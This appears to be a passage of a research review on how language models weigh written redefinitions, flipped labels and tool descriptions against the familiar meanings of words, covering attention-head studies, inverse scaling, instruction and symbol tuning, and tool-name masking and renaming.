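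Reversing and weakening the output of one memory head in Pythia-1.4B raised the share of prompts on which the model gave the supplied answer from 26 to 86.2 percent, and cut the share on which it gave the remembered answer from 43 to 4 percent. Getting the model to favor the remembered answer was harder, and the same adjustment did not work on a broader set of facts. The head mainly promoted geographical words, so it did not control the choice between memory and context in general.

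In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) traced how the conflict develops in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Information from the question reaches the last token first. In later layers, memory heads bring in the remembered answer and context heads bring in the supplied one, and the conflict arises where the two meet. Across eight models, removing some heads raised the use of remembered answers from 49.7 to 93.7 percent, and removing others raised the use of supplied answers from 50.3 to 88.8 percent.

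These experiments are good evidence for competition because changing a few components can shift the answer in either direction. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) extends the idea to models whose training contained conflicting facts. It locates the conflict in the last few layers and suggests, though not conclusively, that the answer depends on which internal circuit the prompt activates most strongly.

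However, heads can also favour the remembered answer by suppressing the supplied one. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) used prompts that began with "Redefine:", stated a false claim, such as that Google developed the iPhone, and asked the model to complete the sentence again. GPT-2 favoured the supplied answer in 96 percent of 10,000 prompts. Two heads strongly supported the remembered fact, mainly by attending to the supplied answer and lowering its score. Multiplying one attention value in each of these heads by five made GPT-2 favour the remembered answer about half the time.

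Wang's results are harder to interpret because a fall in the score of the defined answer could mean either that the model lost the link between the word and its new meaning, or that attention heads favouring the familiar answer lowered the score. Measuring the logits of the defined and familiar answers separately is necessary, but it cannot by itself distinguish a binding failure from competition between the two answers.

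The heads may not respond to the conflict. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, repeated the experiment with prompts that stated the true fact. GPT-2's accuracy fell below 90 percent when they strengthened the heads by multiplying the attention values by five, and below 70 percent when they multiplied them by ten. Accuracy should not have fallen if the heads suppressed only false statements. The heads seem to discourage copying from the prompt in general, and their effect also varied with the subject of the facts.

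A general bias against copying would make "forest" less likely after a neutral word as well as after "doctor". If the effect were the same size in both prompts, it would cancel out of the interference measure. The bias could still cause wrong answers, but those errors would not come from the familiar meaning of "doctor".

### Errors attributed to misdirected attention

Kim (2025) makes the boldest claim for the binding view in *Task Schema and Binding*, arguing that strong prior knowledge causes errors by making a model attend to the wrong example. The study covers nine models with 370 million to 13 billion parameters, one of which, Mamba, does not use attention. Its prompts contain demonstrations, such as names paired with sports, from which the model must work out the answer to a new question.

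Kim separates two things a model could learn from these examples. The task schema is the general pattern, such as matching a name with a sport, and binding is the particular pair, such as Tim with basketball. Copying activations from a task about food into one about sport shifted the model towards food words in every trial. Copying them from a prompt where Tim plays basketball into one where he plays tennis produced the answer "basketball" only 62 percent of the time.

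Those percentages are hard to compare because the first test looked for a shift towards a whole category of words, while the second required one exact answer. The binding test also patched a late layer, where the model may already have retrieved the answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues checked for this problem by copying activations from a prompt whose answer, "cod", did not appear in the original prompt. The model did not answer "cod" when they patched the layer before retrieval, but it did when they patched the next layer. Kim does not report a similar check, so the 62 percent may include cases where the patch transferred the answer "basketball" rather than its link with Tim.

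The claim about attention rests on a much smaller analysis of OPT-1.3B, in which the model made 11 errors on 24 questions. Eight errors matched the answer from another demonstration, which Kim labels recency bias. None matched the answer the model preferred without demonstrations, which Kim labels prior competition. Kim reports these rates as 72.7 and 0 percent. The other three errors fit neither category.

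An answer copied from the wrong demonstration is consistent with a binding error, but Kim classified the errors from the answers alone and did not measure the model's attention. The recency category also includes answers from any other demonstration, not just the latest. The sample of 11 errors is too small to rule out competition. If competition caused one error in five, a sample of that size would still contain no such errors about 9 percent of the time.

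A more basic problem is that the tasks do not create the conflict in question. Kim measures prior knowledge as the probability of the correct answer without demonstrations. A high-prior task is therefore one where training supports the right answer, such as naming a country's capital. None of the listed task types teaches the model a false capital or gives a familiar word a new meaning. Because remembered answers have so little opportunity to conflict with correct ones, a count of zero is weak evidence about redefinition.

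The study is also inconsistent about the effect of prior knowledge. Its results give success rates of 83.3 percent for high-prior questions and 41.7 percent for low-prior ones, but its discussion of applications reverses the two figures. The eight copied answers are a reason to look for binding errors in redefinition tests, but they do not show that attention causes those errors or that competition is unimportant.

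### An experiment to separate the explanations

A reply of "hospital" is consistent with both views. The familiar meaning may have overridden the new one, or the model may have lost the new meaning and used the old one instead. The two-entry glossary is a better test because it contains another new meaning that the model could confuse with the right one. If "doctor" means "forest" and "piano" means "desert", a question about "doctor" gives two useful margins, "forest" against "hospital" and "forest" against "desert".

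Competition from "hospital" should take probability from "forest" and "desert" in the same proportion, leaving the margin between them unchanged. A binding failure should make the model less sure which of the two belongs to "doctor", so that margin should shrink. The following figures are invented:

| Prompt and cause of interference | P("forest") | P("desert") | P("hospital") | "Forest" against "hospital" | "Forest" against "desert" |
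|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral control | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 4.1 nats | 3.0 nats |
| Conflict, competition only | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.2 nats | 3.0 nats |
| Conflict, binding failure | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.2 nats | 0.2 nats |

The usual measure of interference is about 3.9 nats in both conflict rows, but their values in the last column differ. An intermediate result would suggest that both causes contribute. Researchers would need to swap the two meanings in half of the prompts, in case "doctor" is more closely associated with forests than with deserts. The neutral control would replace both familiar words.

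Patching could then test the cause. If competition is responsible, weakening the heads found to promote "hospital" in a prompt without a glossary should restore the margin of "forest" over "hospital". If binding has failed, the same change should leave "forest" and "desert" about equally likely. Strengthening the tags that pair "doctor" with "forest", using tags estimated from neutral glossaries, should separate "forest" from "desert" after a binding failure but do little if the link was already intact.

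Wang recommends a donor test to check where the link is stored. Two donors would each define a neutral word as "big", but the first would use the same neutral word as the other patches and the second would use a different one. If the vector for "big" contains a link to a particular word, the second donor should restore less of the margin than the first. If only the word "big" matters, both should restore the same amount.

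Reassigned codebooks would suit these tests better than opposite meanings. Models often choose the wrong label with reassigned codebooks, so the researchers could study actual errors. Each wrong label also belongs to another definition, which the model might have confused with the right one.

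## Whether size and training weaken the pull of familiar meanings

A larger model might handle redefinitions better or worse than a smaller one. It has learned the familiar meanings of words more thoroughly, which could make them harder to override, but it is also better at using the information in its prompt. Instruction tuning could also help or hurt. It trains a model to do what the prompt asks, but the training examples mostly use labels in their ordinary sense.

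The early experiments on this question mostly changed the examples in a prompt and gave no written definition. A model that sees positive reviews marked "negative" has to infer that the labels are swapped, whereas a codebook states the new meaning. A model could be good at inferring new meanings from examples but bad at following written definitions, or the reverse.

### Random labels and flipped labels

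*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) reported that models lost very little accuracy when researchers replaced the labels in the demonstrations with random ones. The demonstrations helped mainly by showing which labels were possible, what kind of text to expect and how to format an answer.

Experiments with random labels suggest that models often rely on the familiar meanings of labels and learn little from how the examples pair inputs with labels. But these experiments cannot show whether a model can learn a new mapping, because random labels do not contain one. In a task with two labels, about half of the random labels are correct, so the examples support neither the familiar mapping nor its opposite.

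Flipped labels do give a model evidence for the opposite mapping. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues gave models 16 examples of each label and flipped the labels on a growing share of them. They used six two-label tasks, such as judging sentiment and detecting hate speech, and scored the models' test answers against the original labels. Accuracy below 50 percent therefore meant that a model was following the flipped labels.

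OpenAI's text-davinci-002 averaged 90.3 percent accuracy with normal labels and 22.5 percent when every demonstration had a flipped label. Answers were scored against the normal labels, so the model would have scored 9.7 percent if it had used the flipped labels as accurately as the normal ones. At 22.5 percent, it followed the flipped labels most of the time. Small models' accuracy changed little when the labels were flipped and often stayed above 50 percent. Jerry Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override a label's familiar meaning emerges with size.

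GPT-3 fits that conclusion poorly. Its largest version has about 175 billion weights, but its accuracy fell only to the level of guessing. The researchers counted every GPT-3 model as small because the models all behaved alike, so the conclusion is partly circular. Differences in training may matter as much as size here.

The researchers also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar" as a neutral control. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones, so the small models had relied more on the label names. With these labels, on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion weights did no better than guessing, while the one with 540 billion did much better.

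The neutral labels also help to explain why instruction tuning made PaLM worse at following flipped labels. Flan-PaLM is the instruction-tuned version of PaLM. With "foo" and "bar", the smallest Flan-PaLM scored 9.6 percentage points higher than the smallest PaLM, so it was better at learning new labels from examples. With flipped labels, PaLM's accuracy against the original labels fell as low as 31 percent, which means it often followed the flipped ones, while no Flan-PaLM model did clearly worse than guessing. Since the tuned models could learn a new mapping, the familiar names seem to have interfered with learning the flipped one.

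Instruction tuning does not always have this effect, since text-davinci-002 belongs to a family of instruction-tuned models and followed flipped labels well. Flan-PaLM's training used ordinary label names, which may have rewarded it for relying on them.

### Recognising a task and learning a new one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) offered an explanation for these results in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*. In their account, a model can use demonstrations to recognize a familiar task and apply what it already knows (task recognition), or to learn a mapping it did not see in pretraining (task learning). In tests on GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models, task learning improved with model size and with more demonstrations, but task recognition improved with neither.

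On this account, random labels do little harm because a model can still recognise the task. To follow flipped labels, it has to learn a new mapping, which small models do poorly.

The two abilities may also interfere with each other. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that the abilities compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition was associated with worse use of demonstrations. A combination of two small models outperformed a single model with more than twice as many parameters, which is another reason to doubt that size alone determines how well a model learns from examples.

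### A measure that is always zero

These experiments used models that are now several generations old. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight newer open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and concluded that models of this size cannot override what labels mean. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of zero for every model and task.

The rate counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which no answer can do. For example, if a review's true label is POS, its flipped label is NEG, and an answer can match only one of them. The same is true of the tasks with three or four labels, because Krishna Kumar changed every label. A model that flipped every answer perfectly would score zero, as would a model that ignored the demonstrations, so the zeros provide no evidence about the models.

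Agreement with the flipped labels is a more useful measure. The table gives results for two collections of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, after eight demonstrations. The flipped-label figures are 100 minus the accuracy Krishna Kumar reports, because each task has only two labels and the study excludes invalid answers.

| Model | SST-2: accuracy, normal labels | SST-2: agreement, flipped labels | IMDB: accuracy, normal labels | IMDB: agreement, flipped labels |
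|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.9% | 62.6% | 92.2% | 58.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 92.5% | 52.6% | 93.7% | 51.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 90.7% | 44.2% | 90.8% | 48.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 91.8% | 39.1% | 76.0% | 63.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 47.9% | 94.0% | 34.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 84.2% | 33.1% | 83.2% | 40.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 90.7% | 18.4% | 92.2% | 18.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 93.1% | 37.0% | 95.0% | 42.6% |

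Krishna Kumar's main text covers Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose agreement of 52.6 and 51.6 percent is close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The model could do the task with normal labels, classifying more than 92 percent of the same kinds of review correctly. The flipped demonstrations changed a large share of its answers but did not teach it the new mapping.

The base version of Llama-3.1-8B went further, with agreement on SST-2 rising from 21.5 percent with one flipped demonstration to 33.6 percent with four and 62.6 percent with eight. It might have continued to rise with more. The result with eight is fairly close to the best result in the earlier study for PaLM, a much larger model, which corresponds to about 69 percent. However, PaLM saw 32 demonstrations per prompt, and its figure averages six tasks.

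The base version also followed the flipped labels more often than the instruction-tuned version did on four of the five two-label tasks, which matches the pattern in PaLM and Flan-PaLM. Size had no steady effect within the Gemma family, where the 4-billion-parameter model followed the flipped labels least.

On news topics, which have four labels, 43.9 percent of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers matched the true label and 20.8 percent matched the changed one. The remaining 35.3 percent matched neither, while 14.4 percent of its answers were wrong with normal labels. Mistral-7B also gave many answers that matched neither mapping with reassigned codebooks.

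The prompts may also have made flipping harder. Each began with an ordinary instruction, for example to classify a review's sentiment as POS or NEG, so the demonstrations conflicted with both the instruction and the label names.

### Symbol tuning

If ordinary training rewards a model for relying on label names, training with meaningless labels might undo the effect. Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, tried this on Flan-PaLM. They took 22 classification datasets, removed the task instructions and replaced the labels with arbitrary ones from a set of about 30,000 numbers, words and strings of letters. Each training prompt contained 2 to 10 examples per label. "Foo" might stand for a positive review in one prompt and a different symbol might in another, so the model had to work out the mapping from the examples to succeed.

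The researchers then tested the models on 11 datasets that they had not used in training, with new symbols. Every prompt contained demonstrations, and guessing would give an average accuracy of 42.4 percent. The table shows accuracy before and after symbol tuning:

| Model | Familiar labels, with instructions | Arbitrary labels, with instructions | Arbitrary labels, no instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
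| Flan-PaLM-8B | 63.9 → 57.6% | 42.4 → 58.2% | 44.2 → 52.8% |
| Flan-PaLM-62B | 74.3 → 75.5% | 57.0 → 71.4% | 50.5 → 60.3% |
| Flan-PaLM-540B | 82.2 → 84.4% | 70.7 → 80.0% | 58.1 → 63.6% |

Symbol tuning helped all three models with arbitrary labels. The smallest model got worse with familiar labels, possibly because it had learned to ignore useful names, but the larger models did not.

Wei, Hou and colleagues also tested flipped labels, which they had not used in training. Before symbol tuning, the models mostly kept the original labels. After it, the share of answers that followed the flipped labels rose by 26.5 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter model, 33.7 for the 62-billion one and 34.0 for the largest. On average, the tuned models still did not do significantly better than guessing, though they clearly favoured the flipped labels on some datasets.

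Fine-tuning on codebooks had the opposite effect. It strengthened the original labels because they were correct in every training example. This contrast suggests that the effect depends on whether the labels change during training. But symbol tuning taught the models to learn labels from demonstrations, and the study did not test whether they would also follow a written redefinition. An equivalent method for definitions would give a new set of labels in each prompt and explain them in words, without examples.

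### Redefined symbols and larger models

The best-known evidence that size makes redefinition harder comes from Redefine, the task with the question that redefines π as 462. Redefine won a prize in a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. Human checkers agreed with all the answers they sampled. In every model family that *Inverse Scaling* covers, the smallest model did better than chance and the largest did worse than the smallest.

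Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, repeated the contest's tasks with PaLM models, the largest of which had about twice as many parameters as any model in the contest. On six of the 11 tasks, accuracy fell at first and then recovered in the largest model. On Redefine, it kept falling. The table gives PaLM's accuracy by number of parameters, where guessing would score 50 percent:

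| Prompt | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redefinition and question only | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% |
| With a randomly chosen worked example | 64.8% | 68.2% | 67.1% | 69.1% |
| With the same worked example each time | 69.3% | 65.2% | 64.6% | 65.3% |
| With that example and its reasoning | 47.8% | 62.5% | 64.8% | 71.4% |

A single random example raised the largest model's accuracy by 25 points, and larger models no longer did worse than smaller ones. The largest model could therefore apply many of the redefinitions but often did not without an example. These PaLM models had no instruction tuning, so they may have failed partly because they did not treat the redefinition as an instruction to follow.

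The rise with size in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because it comes partly from the smallest model's poor result. Wei, Kim and colleagues had to score the answers in that row by checking the text the model wrote, whereas for the other rows they compared the probabilities of two given answers. Adding the reasoning raised the largest model's accuracy by about six points.

The small models may score well without understanding the instruction. One question asks for the first digit of "998+109", with an instruction to treat numbers as text and not do any calculation. The right answer is 9, but a model that adds the numbers gets 1107 and answers 1. A model that cannot add has little reason to choose 1, so it may answer correctly anyway. Wei, Kim and colleagues suggest that inverse scaling occurs when models become able to do an easier, competing task before they can do the intended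 one. If so, the scores fall partly because larger models know more.

Later models did not show a similar decline when they reasoned for longer. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on Redefine with different amounts of reasoning. Accuracy stayed about the same for the OpenAI models and rose for Claude. The experiment did not vary model size, so it does not show whether larger current models do better than smaller ones. In the tests with redefined physical constants, Stringli and colleagues found that the prompt and answer format affected the results, but that models could still fall back on memorised values.

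In Resisting Correction, another task from the contest, a model must repeat a sentence exactly, including any mistakes. If the sentence contains "prios", the model should write "prios", although "priors" is much more common. Larger models corrected such errors more often, and the trend was stronger in some models trained further to follow instructions. As with Flan-PaLM, this training could make a model worse at departing from familiar text, even though the prompt told it to copy.

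### Instructions that oppose a model's habits

More recent instruction-tuned models provide better evidence about size. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) told Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters to choose a wrong option in a multiple-choice test, report the opposite of a text's sentiment, or give twice the answer to an arithmetic problem. The words keep their usual meanings in these tasks, but a model that follows the sentiment instruction labels positive reviews "negative", as it would if it followed flipped demonstrations.

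To separate disobedience from lack of ability, the researchers looked only at questions that a model answered correctly under a normal instruction. The failure rate is the share of these questions for which it still gave the ordinary answer when told not to. The table shows results from one dataset for each task, averaged over three wordings of the instruction:

| Parameters | Choose a wrong option (RACE-Middle) | Give the opposite sentiment (Rotten Tomatoes) | Double the answer (MultiArith) |
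|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 95.72% | 93.57% | 60.69% |
| 2 billion | 97.97% | 84.14% | 21.51% |
| 4 billion | 80.74% | 36.83% | 19.91% |
| 9 billion | 25.09% | 49.92% | 5.19% |
| 27 billion | 4.15% | 8.63% | 17.73% |

The smallest model almost always gave the true sentiment when told to give the opposite, while the largest usually followed the instruction. But the improvement with size was uneven, and the largest model did worse than the 9-billion-parameter one on doubling.

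The wording of the instruction also mattered a great deal for medium-sized models. On a set of financial texts, the 9-billion-parameter model's failure rate averaged 57.29 percent across the three wordings, with a standard deviation of 47.46. Three percentages can have that mean and spread only if one is below 7 percent and the other two average more than 80. The model could evidently reverse the sentiment, but with some wordings it usually didn't.

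The results, from a single model family with reasoning switched off, suggest that recent models get much better at overriding a habitual answer as they grow, at least when clearly instructed to. Following such an instruction is closer to following a definition than learning from flipped demonstrations is. But it may be easier than following a definition, because the model can find the usual answer and then reverse it, whereas a codebook that moves the definition of protest to MOBILIZE requires a more complicated change.

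### Earlier replies that contradict an instruction

Being good at learning from examples can cause a model to disregard an instruction. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) told a model how to answer every question, then inserted up to 50 exchanges in which the assistant had not followed the instruction. They then asked a final question to see whether the model would follow the instruction or the examples. In one test, the instruction was to answer "USA" every time, but all the earlier replies were "EU".

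Across 13 models, the average rate of following fixed-output instructions like this one ranged from 1 percent for Qwen3-235B to 99 percent for Llama-3.3-70B, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 49 percent. For instructions that required a varied reply, such as a translation or code, the rates ranged from 4 to 70 percent.

Size and general ability did not explain the differences in the fixed-output tests. Qwen3-30B followed these instructions slightly more often than the much larger Qwen3-235B, at 4 percent, and scores on two standard benchmarks did not predict the results. For the varied replies, models that scored higher on an instruction-following benchmark tended to do better, but the correlation of .55 was just short of statistical significance.

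Llama-3.3-70B was extremely good at following a simple instruction despite contrary examples. This is surprising because it performed poorly with reassigned codebooks, which required it to attach new meanings to familiar labels.

Training also affected which instructions the models followed. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 87 percent of instructions to give a fixed reply when that reply agreed with known facts or its trained values, such as saying that the earth is round. It followed 6 percent when the instruction was to say the opposite and the earlier replies gave the true or favoured statement. In that case, both the model's training and the examples conflicted with the instruction. A reassigned codebook also conflicts with both when its demonstrations keep the original labels.

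Camassa and Shiller found that examples had a stronger effect when each reply was a single short answer than when replies were varied sentences. Results were similar for fixed outputs and for a task where the model had to read the question to label it as science or humanities. Codebook answers are also short labels, so old examples may be especially hard to override in classification.

Reasoning raised GPT-5.2's rate of following fixed-output instructions from 17 to 64 percent and Hermes-4-70B's from 2 to 68 percent, although the paper elsewhere gives GPT-5.2's rate without reasoning as 10 percent. In some cases, Hermes reached the instructed answer in its reasoning but then gave the other one. Reasoning had less consistent effects in the translation experiment, where it helped GPT-5.5 ignore a definition when asked to but did not help the Qwen models do so.

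### Cues from instruction tuning

Instruction tuning can also give ordinary words new associations. *Superfluous Instruction* (Suzuki, Sakai and colleagues, 2025) studied models trained with FLAN, a collection of templates that turn existing datasets into instructions. Because the templates for a task tend to repeat certain words, a model may learn to treat those words as signs of the task.

The researchers added a phrase to test instructions, telling the model to answer "without generating unrelated text". They then replaced "text" with words common in the templates, such as "questions", "summaries" and "hypotheses". None of these changes should affect the answer to a multiple-choice question.

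With the original instruction, the 20-billion-parameter FLAN-UL2 scored 53.1 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Its average fell to 33.3 percent when the added phrase contained one of the template words. The 3-billion-parameter FLAN-T5-XL fell only from 47.1 to 45.8 percent. This difference may not be due to size, because the two models also come from different base models.

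The effect varied between words. "Answers" lowered FLAN-UL2's score by 1.2 points, while "questions" lowered it by 35.1 points, to 18.0 percent. Guessing among four options would give 25 percent, so some replies were probably not valid options. "Questions" may have led the model to produce a different kind of text, which the scoring counted as wrong.

These models are older and were trained in an unusually uniform style, so the size of the effect may differ in current models. But the experiment shows that not all of a word's associations come from pretraining. Tuning on a dataset that always uses a label in one way can strengthen the meaning that a later prompt is meant to replace.

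### What size and training change

Larger models are generally better at learning a new mapping from demonstrations, but the effect of size on written redefinitions is less consistent. In PaLM, which had no instruction tuning, the familiar answer was harder to override in larger models. In translation, however, larger models used new definitions more often, and in Wang's tests they showed slightly less interference. The Qwen3.5 results also favour larger models. Size therefore seems to help recent instruction-tuned models more than it hurts them, though a model that can apply a definition may still not follow it when the examples disagree.

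Instruction tuning makes models more likely to follow instructions in a prompt, and it lowered interference on average in Wang's tests. But when the training uses labels only in their ordinary sense, it can make those labels harder to redefine through examples. Symbol tuning reverses much of that effect by training on arbitrary labels instead.

Symbol tuning could still be a poor remedy for codebooks, because a model that relies more on demonstrations might follow old examples even when a new definition contradicts them. To test this, researchers could compare base, instruction-tuned and symbol-tuned versions of one model on the same texts, flipping the labels through a definition alone, through demonstrations alone, and through a definition that the demonstrations contradict.

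## Tool calls and output schemas: names against descriptions

Tool calls create the same conflict in everyday software. A model may have dozens of tools to choose from, written by different companies. Here is an invented and simplified definition from a shop's assistant:

```json
{
  "name": "check_stock",
  "description": "Returns the current share price of a listed company.",
  "parameters": {
    "symbol": {"type": "string"},
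    "currency": {"type": "string", "enum": ["USD", "EUR"]}
  }
}
```

| Part | In this example | What it specifies |
|---|---|---|
| Name | `check_stock` | What the model writes to call the tool |
| Description | "Returns the current share price..." | What the tool does |
| Parameter names | `symbol`, `currency` | The inputs the tool needs |
| Types | `string` | The form of each input, here text |
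| Permitted values | `USD`, `EUR` | The only currencies the tool accepts |

Suppose the assistant also has a tool named `lookup_item`, which returns how many units of a product are in the warehouse. If a customer asks how many blue mugs are left, `check_stock` sounds like the right tool, but only `lookup_item` returns that number. The tool's description is the explicit definition, and the lexical association comes from its name.

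### Why a valid call can still be wrong

Many systems use constrained decoding to make sure a call has the right form. Before the model picks each token, the software works out which tokens could continue a valid call and sets the probability of all the others to zero, so the model cannot invent a tool, leave out a bracket or give the currency as "pounds".

Removing nonexistent tools from the options does not help the model choose between two valid ones. Suppose, for simplicity, that each tool name is a single token, and that the model gives `check_stock` a probability of 0.45, `lookup_item` 0.25, and nonexistent tools the remaining 0.30. Removing the nonexistent tools raises the first two probabilities to about 0.64 and 0.36. Their ratio stays the same, so the margin is still ln(0.25/0.45), about −0.59 nats, and the wrong tool, `check_stock`, is still more likely.

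*Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that constrained decoding raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate of correct tool choices on one benchmark from 49.5 to 78.1 percent, largely by eliminating format errors. But on questions where none of the listed tools was suitable, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell from 83.6 to 60.9 percent, even though "None" was still a permitted answer. The researchers suggest that the restriction pushed the model towards naming a tool. Two Llama models improved on the same questions, so constrained decoding does not always have this effect.

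Schemas also cannot express some rules, such as a requirement that two fields agree. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) put the schema in the prompt, without constrained decoding, and checked the replies of nine OpenAI and Anthropic models. Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 failed. One rule required identifiers to begin with a letter, but a GPT-5.6 model wrote `888_7th_avenue` for an entity named after its street address. Constrained decoding could have enforced this rule, but it could not have determined which valid identifier the developer wanted.

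A model must also decide whether to call a tool at all. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) describes a chemistry question that Qwen3-8B answered correctly under four of five wordings, each time by calling a tool that counts atoms. Under the fifth, it tried to count the atoms itself and got the answer wrong. Changing the tool description, or using the model's built-in format for tool calls, removed any detectable effect of wording on comparisons between models in chemistry.

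### How much models rely on tool names

The idea that a model should learn what a service does from a written description is older than tool calling. Google researchers popularised schema-guided dialogue around 2019 with a public dataset. In this approach, a system received descriptions of a service's functions and inputs so that it could handle services it had not been trained on. A system that had learned only the usual names would fail when a new service used different ones.

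A simple way to measure this reliance is to make the names uninformative and keep the descriptions. *Live API-Bench* (2025) replaced each tool's name with "func" and a number, and accuracy fell slightly on one of its three datasets and severely on the other two. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a list of 15 simple tools and found much less reliance on names. When they renamed the tools `tool_00` to `tool_14`, Qwen 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B still chose correctly every time, and Gemma 3 4B fell from 100 to 80 percent. Small models can therefore choose from descriptions when the tools are few and easy to tell apart.

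At the extreme, a model can rely on a familiar tool name even when the prompt contains neither the name nor a description. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (2026) reports that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss called an undefined tool named `apply_patch` 860 times. The paper attributes such calls to tools the model knew from training. When the researchers defined the tools they had discovered, the model called them far more often.

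### Hiding names during training

One remedy is to train models on tools whose names mean nothing. Lin and colleagues did this in 2024 with function masking, which they used to train the Hammer models. For each masked training example, the method has four steps:

1. Replace the tool names with random strings, so that `check_stock` might become `xq7f`.
2. Replace the parameter names in the same way.
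3. Randomise the default values of the parameters and add them to the descriptions.
4. Rewrite the correct answer using the new strings.

The model can then find the right tool only from its description or the rest of its definition. The researchers also added 7,500 examples in which they removed the correct tool from the list, so the right response was an empty list.

The best comparison is with xLAM-7B-fc, an earlier model trained on the same collection of 60,000 tool calls without masking. The table gives average F1 over five test sets:

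| Model | Correct tool | Correct tool and arguments |
|---|---|---|
| xLAM-7B-fc | 72.57 | 67.65 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B with Hammer's training | 85.42 | 74.94 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 85.94 | 59.84 |
| Hammer-7B, the same Qwen model after Hammer's training | 89.72 | 76.21 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 88.29 | 78.79 |

The first two models started from DeepSeek-Coder, so the difference between them comes mostly from the training method, though the extra 7,500 examples may account for part of it. The Qwen model was already good at choosing tools, and the training mainly improved its arguments.

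On the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test, Hammer-7B scored 83.92 overall, compared with 79.41 for xLAM-7B-fc and 85.79 for the best GPT-4 version at the time. But Hammer-7B scored lower than xLAM-7B-fc, 72.87 against 79.76, on the part that tests whether a model recognises that no tool fits. Adding more training examples with no suitable tool made a smaller model better at declining when none fits, but worse at calling tools.

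Masking a large share of the training examples also made a 1.5-billion-parameter model learn more slowly on the benchmark it was training on, though it did better on a different one. This is consistent with familiar names being a useful shortcut within one collection of tools but an unreliable one outside it.

When the researchers replaced all the names in a test with random strings, a small xLAM model's performance dropped sharply and Hammer's dropped much less. Hammer was trained on random names, so this result shows that it learned to work without informative names, but not how it would handle misleading ones.

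In *One Task, Many Interfaces*, Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) point out that masking names leaves other shortcuts, such as a tool's position in the list. Their method hides names both during training and in use. Software replaces every tool name with an identifier like `function_01` before it reaches the model, then restores the original name in the model's call. During training, the model also receives a second version of each tool list with new identifiers, a different order and inferior copies of the tools. The method penalises the model if its probabilities for equivalent tools differ between the two versions.

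The accuracy of an ordinary tool-calling agent fell by nearly 25 percent under kinds of change that the model had not seen in training, and the new method recovered 10.5 percent. The model never sees the original names, so they cannot mislead it, but a misleading description still can. More generally, whoever writes a tool's name and description can influence which tool a model chooses.

### Renaming tools to suit the model

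Lee and colleagues take the opposite approach. Their method, PA-Tool, leaves the model alone and gives each tool a name that the model already expects. It has three steps:

1. Show the model the tool's description and ask for a suitable name 32 times, with some randomness.
2. For each suggestion, count how many of the others have nearly the same spelling. Two names count as similar if the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other is at most 20 percent of the length of the longest suggestion.
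3. Choose the suggestion with the highest count. If there is a tie, choose the one closest to the name the model gives without randomness.

The method renames parameters in the same way, and software uses a table of old and new names to translate the calls back. The researchers call the count in the second step peakedness, and it is meant to measure how familiar a name is. To check this, they trained models repeatedly on a set of tool definitions, and peakedness rose by up to 25.8 percent.

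They tested PA-Tool on MetaTool, which has 199 tools, and RoTBench, which has 568. These are the percentages of correct tool choices for Llama-3.1-8B. The first four columns are parts of MetaTool:

| Source of the names | Similar tools | Tools for a given user | No suitable tool | Several tools needed | RoTBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5 | 73.9 | 53.5 | 78.7 | 58.1 |
| One suggestion, no randomness | 64.6 | 72.9 | 51.5 | 78.9 | 63.8 |
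| Most common suggestion | 68.8 | 79.3 | 66.4 | 85.7 | 66.7 |
| PA-Tool | 70.4 | 79.9 | 66.0 | 88.3 | 68.6 |
| Human annotators | 69.3 | 78.9 | 63.5 | 86.5 | not tested |

Renaming clearly helped this model, but familiarity may not be the main reason. The human annotators had chosen more intuitive names without consulting the model, and their names did almost as well. Names generated by one model also helped other models. Many of the original names were obscure, such as "Figlet", a tool that turns text into decorative lettering, which PA-Tool renamed `ascii_converter`. Every new name in effect briefly summarizes the description, so it gives the model useful information even if it is not especially familiar.

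The gains were smaller and less consistent in larger models. On RoTBench, GPT-4.1-mini improved from 79.1 to 82.9 percent, while Llama-3.3-70B fell from 75.2 to 74.3. GPT-4.1-mini still gained 12.1 points on questions that needed several tools, where one badly named tool can make the whole answer wrong.

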